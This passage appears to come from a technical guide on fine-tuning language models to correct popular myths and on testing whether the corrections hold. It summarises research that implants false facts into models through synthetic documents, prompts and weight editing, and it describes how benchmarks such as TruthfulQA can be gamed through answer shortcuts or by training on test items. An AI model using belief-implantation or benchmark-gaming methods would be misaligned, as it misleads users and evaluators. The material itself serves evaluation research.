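| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% correct, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% correct, where answers varied most | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
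| 20% correct, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All correct | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE recovered between 55% and 88% of the gap between training on voted labels and training on correct ones. Choosing which examples to label correctly at random, or by where the model's answers varied most, hardly helped. Both methods did better when the researchers discarded the voted labels and trained only on the fifth of the examples with correct labels. For a developer with a few hundred checked facts, adding thousands of unchecked votes may therefore do more harm than good.

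The usual advice to label the most uncertain cases is especially poor for misconceptions, because the model assigns them high confidence. Confident errors are also common. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that on three medical benchmarks, all eight answers agreed for 55–59% of the questions, and 13–22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder benchmark, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

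Checking every confident answer would take a lot of work, but counterevidence can help decide which to check first. In the same work, the model was asked each question again with retrieved documents that argued against its unanimous answer. Wrong answers changed in 14–27% of cases, and correct ones in only 3–6%. Telling the model to argue the other side without giving it documents changed none of 746 answers, so the changes came from the documents rather than the instruction.

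Suppose a developer has 1,000 confident answers, 200 of them wrong, and counter-evidence changes 20% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. If the developer flags the answers that change, 40 of the flagged answers would be wrong and 40 correct. Checking them would therefore find errors 2.5 times as often as checking answers at random from the full set. But 160 errors would go unflagged, so the developer should still check a random sample of the remaining answers, especially on subjects where myths are common.

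Even a correct label can't help if the model never samples the right answer. CARE chooses which questions to label by measuring how much the advantages would differ between using the vote and using the correct label. For the knuckle question, with six myths and two true answers, this difference is as large as it can be, so a label is valuable. If all eight answers to the goldfish question repeat the myth, the advantages are all zero with either kind of label, so that question still needs a correction pair.

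## Judging whether the trained model is less misled

A model that has learned to answer "No, that's a myth" will do well on most tests of misconceptions, whether or not it can tell a myth from a fact. It may also drop the correction when a user objects, or give the correction and then rely on the myth when it writes a lesson plan. Checking for all of this takes several kinds of question, which the developer should ask the model before fine-tuning, the corrected model, and a control model trained on the ordinary data without the corrections.

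### A test plan

| Questions | Example | Failure they detect |
|---|---|---|
| Trained myths, reworded | My gran says popping my fingers will ruin my hands. Will it? | The model learned the training question but not the correction |
| Held-out misconceptions, trained domain | Does sugar make children hyperactive? | It corrects only the claims it trained on |
| Held-out misconceptions, new domain | Was Napoleon unusually short? | It improved on one subject only |
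| True claims that sound like myths | Wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. | Over-correction |
| Facts known before training | Who wrote *Hamlet*? | Lost knowledge |
| Questions with no known answer | What did Cleopatra eat on her tenth birthday? | Invented answers |

The rewordings should change the form of the question as well as its words. If the training set contained questions, the test should also include bare claims and tasks based on the myth. Raza and colleagues point out that a model can say the earth is round when asked but still write flat-earth arguments on request.

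*Held-out misconceptions* appear only in the test. Splitting them by claim requires removing near-duplicates first, since "Does shaving make hair thicker?" and "Does shaved hair grow back coarser?" concern the same myth. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model to accept any fact placed in a tag in its prompt, then tested it on new facts. They dropped every test fact whose vector representation had a cosine similarity above 0.85 with that of a training fact. Splitting by domain keeps a whole subject, such as history, out of training. Some test claims should also come from a collection that other people wrote, because transfer to another dataset was weak in the Alpaca experiments.

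As in the training set, each true claim should match a false one in subject, length and tone. For the known facts, the developer can reuse questions that the model answered correctly during sorting, including some it got right only with certain prompts. When a question has no known answer, the model should say that nobody knows. Inventing an answer and replying "that's a myth" are different errors, so the developer should count them separately.

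### Why a rejection rate needs true controls

The four immunized models of Raza and colleagues rejected an average of 76% of 200 held-out false claims. If a single model scores 76% on 200 claims, its 95% confidence interval is

$$0.76 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.76\times0.24}{200}} \approx 0.76 \pm 0.06$$

or about 70% to 82%. The rise from 45.8% before training is much too large to be luck. But Mistral-7B's lead over Llama-2-7B, 79.0% to 74.5%, is only nine claims and could easily be chance. Halving the interval takes four times as many claims.

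Adding rewordings of the same claims helps much less than adding new claims. With $n$ claims, $m$ wordings of each and a correlation $\rho$ between results on the same claim, the test is about as informative as one with $nm/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent claims. For 200 claims in five wordings each, with a correlation of 0.8, the 1,000 test items are equivalent to about 238 independent claims.

Comparing two versions of a model claim by claim is more informative than comparing their totals. Suppose version A rejects 152 false claims and version B rejects 158. If B rejects the same 152 plus six more, all six changes favor B, and a split that one-sided would occur by luck about 3% of the time. If B instead gains 20 claims and loses 14, a difference at least that large would occur by luck about 40% of the time.

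None of this helps if every claim in the test is false. The table shows four models tested on 200 false claims, then on the same claims plus 200 true ones. The rates for true claims are invented.

| Model | False claims rejected | True claims accepted | Score on false claims only | Score with true controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Rejects 76% of claims, true or false | 76% | 24% | 76% | 50% |
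| Useful after training | 76% | 90% | 76% | 83% |
| Before training | 46% | 95% | 46% | 70.5% |

The model that rejects every claim scores highest when the test contains only false claims, but when true claims are included as controls, it does no better than chance and falls below the untrained model. The immunization results lack such controls, so they can't show which of the two models that score 76% the trained models more closely resemble.

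Even 83% can be too optimistic, because users make many more true claims than false ones. If 13% of 1,000 claims were false, the share that Wang, Shwartz and Gonen found among real questions, the useful model would reject 99 false claims and 87 true ones. Nearly half of its corrections would be wrong, so the developer should set a separate limit on how many true claims the model may reject.

### Grading answers in the model's own words

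Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but users don't usually supply answer options when they ask a question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) recommend letting the model answer freely and having a second model decide whether its answer matches a reference. They tested this on hard maths problems that a program could mark reliably, and used Scott's $\pi$ to measure agreement with the program's marks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

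| Way of marking | Agreement with the correct marks |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, matching to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, matching to the reference | 0.98 |

A small model given the correct answer was a better grader than a model hundreds of times larger without it. Having a reference answer matters when testing for misconceptions, because a judge without one may hold the same misconception. But corrections are harder to match to a reference than maths answers, so people should check a sample of the grades.

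A judge marking answers about a misconception needs a statement of the truth and a statement of the myth, and should record whether each answer supports the truth, the myth, both or neither. Sutradhar and Roger gave their judge a description of the real world and a description of a world where the false fact was true, without saying which was which. The judge had to decide which world the answer fitted, so its verdict depended less on its own beliefs.

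Unclear answers should count in the total when scoring a model. If they are left out, a model that became evasive after training could look more truthful, because the remaining answers would be to questions that were easy for it. Slocum and colleagues left them out, which is reasonable when the aim is to compare beliefs.

### Using the correction in related tasks

Slocum and colleagues tested the *belief depth* of implanted false facts, meaning how closely each one behaved like a fact the model had learned in pretraining. They compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts: training on synthetic documents, a persuasive system prompt, and *mechanistic editing*, which directly changes the weights that link a subject to an answer.

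One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model used it, the researchers had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, without ever asking about the temperature directly. In such tasks, models with the system prompt or the document training mostly applied the implanted facts, except for the most implausible ones. Mechanistic editing often changed one consequence of a fact without changing the others.

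A developer can test the goldfish correction with similar questions:

- **A task:** Plan a school project in which pupils train a goldfish and test it again after the holidays.
- **A consequence:** If I always feed my goldfish in the same corner and then go away for a week, will they still gather there?
- **An estimate:** How often would I need to repeat a goldfish's training to keep up a trick?

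None of the questions mentions a memory of a few seconds, but the myth and the truth lead to different answers. If a model answers "months" when asked directly how long a goldfish remembers, but plans a project as if goldfish can't learn, it has learned the correct answer without applying it elsewhere. Direct questions would not detect this problem, just as they largely failed to detect the benefit of more varied training documents in Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

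### Resisting a challenge

A model can also answer direct questions as if it believes something it does not. Slocum and colleagues told an untrained model to pretend that a false fact was true. It scored well for belief in that fact on open and multiple-choice questions, but poorly once they also told it to examine its own reasoning. The persuasive system prompts failed in the same way. Beliefs from document training mostly survived instructions to doubt them and a four-turn debate with another model, although the most implausible ones were fragile. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

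The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on false facts and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, with instructions to look for contradictions. None of their four ways of extending the reasoning consistently weakened the false beliefs, and the model switched between accepting and rejecting a false fact partway through in at most about 10% of cases. A developer therefore can't assume that a reasoning model will correct a learned misconception by thinking longer.

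Sutradhar and Roger found a similar gap between answering direct questions and resisting objections. Training Qwen3-8B with their method on 10,000 other facts raised the share of answers that followed new false facts from 9% to 86% on simple questions. But the trained models gave way to objections more often than models trained on documents about one particular fact.

Their script is easy to adapt. The user asks whether the goldfish claim is accurate, then objects that reliable sources contradict the answer, then says that reference works clearly state the opposite. The correction counts as held only if the model gives it at the start and still gives it after both objections. Each claim should be tested in several such conversations. They used eight.

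Another good test comes from Slocum and colleagues, who told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Common sense often supports a popular myth, so a shallow correction is likely to fail this test.

A model that never changes its answer would pass these tests, so the developer should also include conversations in which the model starts with a wrong answer and the user gives the right one. The aim is a model that keeps the goldfish correction but still revises its answer when a user corrects a different mistake.

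These conversations become less useful as a test if the developer also trains on them. Sutradhar and Roger measured belief partly by whether their model cited the prompt as its source, but they also used reinforcement learning to stop it from doing so. They warn that this made the measure harder to trust. If a developer rewards the model for standing firm, the related tasks would be a better final test.

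### Looking at internal representations

Slocum and colleagues also applied truth probes trained on ordinary statements to the implanted facts. Anthropic explains in a blog post on this approach that if the probe classifies an implanted falsehood as false, the model seems to have kept the real answer, even if it no longer states it. If the probe classifies the falsehood as true, that is evidence of genuine belief.

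This standard probe mostly classified the false facts as true, both after document training and when a system prompt had supplied them. The prompted models gave those facts up under pressure, so a standard probe is not enough by itself either.

A stricter version, the *adversarial probe*, includes implanted facts in the probe's own training data. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They tested each of these 60 topics with a probe trained on the other 59. The probe could identify most implanted falsehoods, but not those about events after the model's training data ended, nor three of the five about earlier events. Identifying a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, since the probe partly responded to how ordinary a statement seemed.

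For the goldfish correction, the developer can compare the standard probe's scores for the truth and the myth before and after training. If the truth already scored higher before training, the model probably already encoded the fact and only needed to start stating it. If the myth still scores higher afterwards, the correction may be shallow, even if the model's answers look good. Scores for single sentences are noisy, so the truth and the myth each need a few dozen wordings, and negative words should appear equally often in both sets.

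### Whether training blurs true and false in general

A probe can also show whether training has damaged the model's handling of truth on other subjects. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an online research post, tested this on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It used a simple probe that gives a statement with activations $x$ the score

$$p(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x),\qquad w=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}$$

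where $\mu_{\text{true}}$ and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ are the average activations for known true and false statements, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The test statements were 40 simple ones, such as that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. The table gives the average score for true statements, the average for false ones and the gap between them.

| Fine-tuning data | 3B: true / false / gap | 8B: true / false / gap |
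|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 / 0.08 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.02 / 0.88 |
| False baking instructions | 0.94 / 0.18 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.04 / 0.78 |
| An invented dwarf planet | 0.96 / 0.17 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.03 / 0.73 |
| Maths that varies by location | 0.92 / 0.14 / 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.03 / 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | not tested | 0.91 / 0.04 / 0.88 |
| Assistant conversations | not tested | 0.92 / 0.03 / 0.89 |
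| Maths problems | not tested | 0.80 / 0.05 / 0.75 |

Training on false facts narrowed the gap in all six runs, and fitting a new probe after training didn't remove the effect. Training on the two kinds of ordinary conversation left the gap unchanged, but training on real maths problems narrowed it by 0.13, nearly as much as the average of 0.15 for false facts in the 8B model. The effect may therefore come from training on any unusual kind of text, rather than from falsehood specifically. The models were also small, and the test had only 40 statements.

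Nearly all of the change in the gap came from lower scores for true statements in the 8B model and from higher scores for false statements in the 3B model. The developer should report the average scores for true and false statements separately, because a lower average for true statements after training on corrections would be an early sign of over-correction.

Sutradhar and Roger used a related check that needs only the model's token probabilities. They asked the model whether each of 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, was real or fictional, and measured how strongly it favoured "real". Training on documents about one false fact weakened the distinction between the two groups much more than their own method did. Scores on three standard knowledge and reasoning tests stayed about the same, so the usual capability tests would not have revealed the damage.

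### What a TruthfulQA score is worth

TruthfulQA is the obvious public test, but a model can score well on some of its formats using skills that have little to do with truth. Lin and colleagues designed it mainly for written answers, but many researchers use its multiple-choice version, which shows the model one true option and several false ones together.

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that two rules could find many of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice answers without the question. The first is to rule out options that imply each other, and the second is to choose the odd one out. As an example of the first, if one option says that "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about smoking weed and another says it is about smoking marijuana, neither can be the only correct answer. Together, the rules could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy, compared with about 22% for guessing. A language model that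 applied them without seeing the questions got about two thirds right.

The benchmark's creators responded with a binary version that pairs each true answer with one false answer, similar in form and length where possible. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that models score similarly on both versions, and that nearly all do slightly better on the new one. If models had been exploiting the extra options, they should have done better on the old version. The creators conclude that past scores are probably valid, but recommend the binary version because future models may use the shortcuts. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, since guessing is right half the time with two options and much less often with five.

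The binary version also has shortcuts. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on half of the answer pairs without the questions, and it chose the true answer in 83% of the other half. Negation is a likely clue. Namjoo and colleagues found that about 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, so an answer that opens this way is true about four times out of five.

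Some models may not use the shortcut in TruthfulQA, which is that true answers tend to start with "No". Ordinary chat training does little to teach it, but fine-tuning on hundreds of corrections easily could. TruthfulQA is therefore least reliable for models fine-tuned on corrections.

Namjoo and colleagues' cleaned subset of 476 pairs reduces the problem. Fourteen open models rank in much the same order on it as on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.915. But removing one shortcut can leave others. Chandak and colleagues found that a model trained only on the answer options scored 93% on a cleaned version of HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, compared with 87% on the original. Answer length is an even simpler shortcut in HaluEval, the source of the questions in the three-stage training experiment. Its hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and its correct ones 2.3, so most of the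 hallucinated answers can be identified by length alone.

TruthfulQA is therefore best used as one of several tests, with written answers, an equal number of true claims, and a separate count of answers that begin with "No".

### Training on public test items

TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been public since 2021, so they can end up in a model's training data by accident or on purpose. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) show how much this can raise a score. They trained very small models on the test questions of HELM-lite, a public collection of ten benchmarks that doesn't include TruthfulQA. A model with 69 million parameters, trained on MMLU's test questions, scored 89.7% on MMLU but below 3% on the other nine benchmarks. The best model on the leaderboard at the time scored 80.9% on MMLU.

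Training on more benchmarks didn't produce general ability. Another small model averaged 87.9% on nine benchmarks whose test questions it had trained on, but scored 5.3% on the one left out. Hasan and colleagues deliberately trained on the test questions for many passes, so accidental exposure would normally have a much smaller effect.

Training on corrections is especially likely to expose a model to benchmark content by accident, because fact-checking sites and TruthfulQA cover many of the same myths. The developer should search the training set for each myth in the benchmark, not just for exact copies of the questions, and either delete the matching corrections or count those questions as covering myths the model was trained on. The developer can also write new questions about the same myths. A model that does much better on the published wording than on the new wording has probably memorised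 the published questions.

The most trustworthy score comes from new claims that the developer keeps private until the end. Using them to choose among saved versions of the model would inflate the chosen version's score. If 20 versions each had a true rejection rate of 76% and made independent errors, the best score on 200 claims would be about 5 or 6 points too high through luck. Versions from the same run tend to make the same errors, which makes the inflation smaller, but choosing the version with a separate set of claims avoids it.
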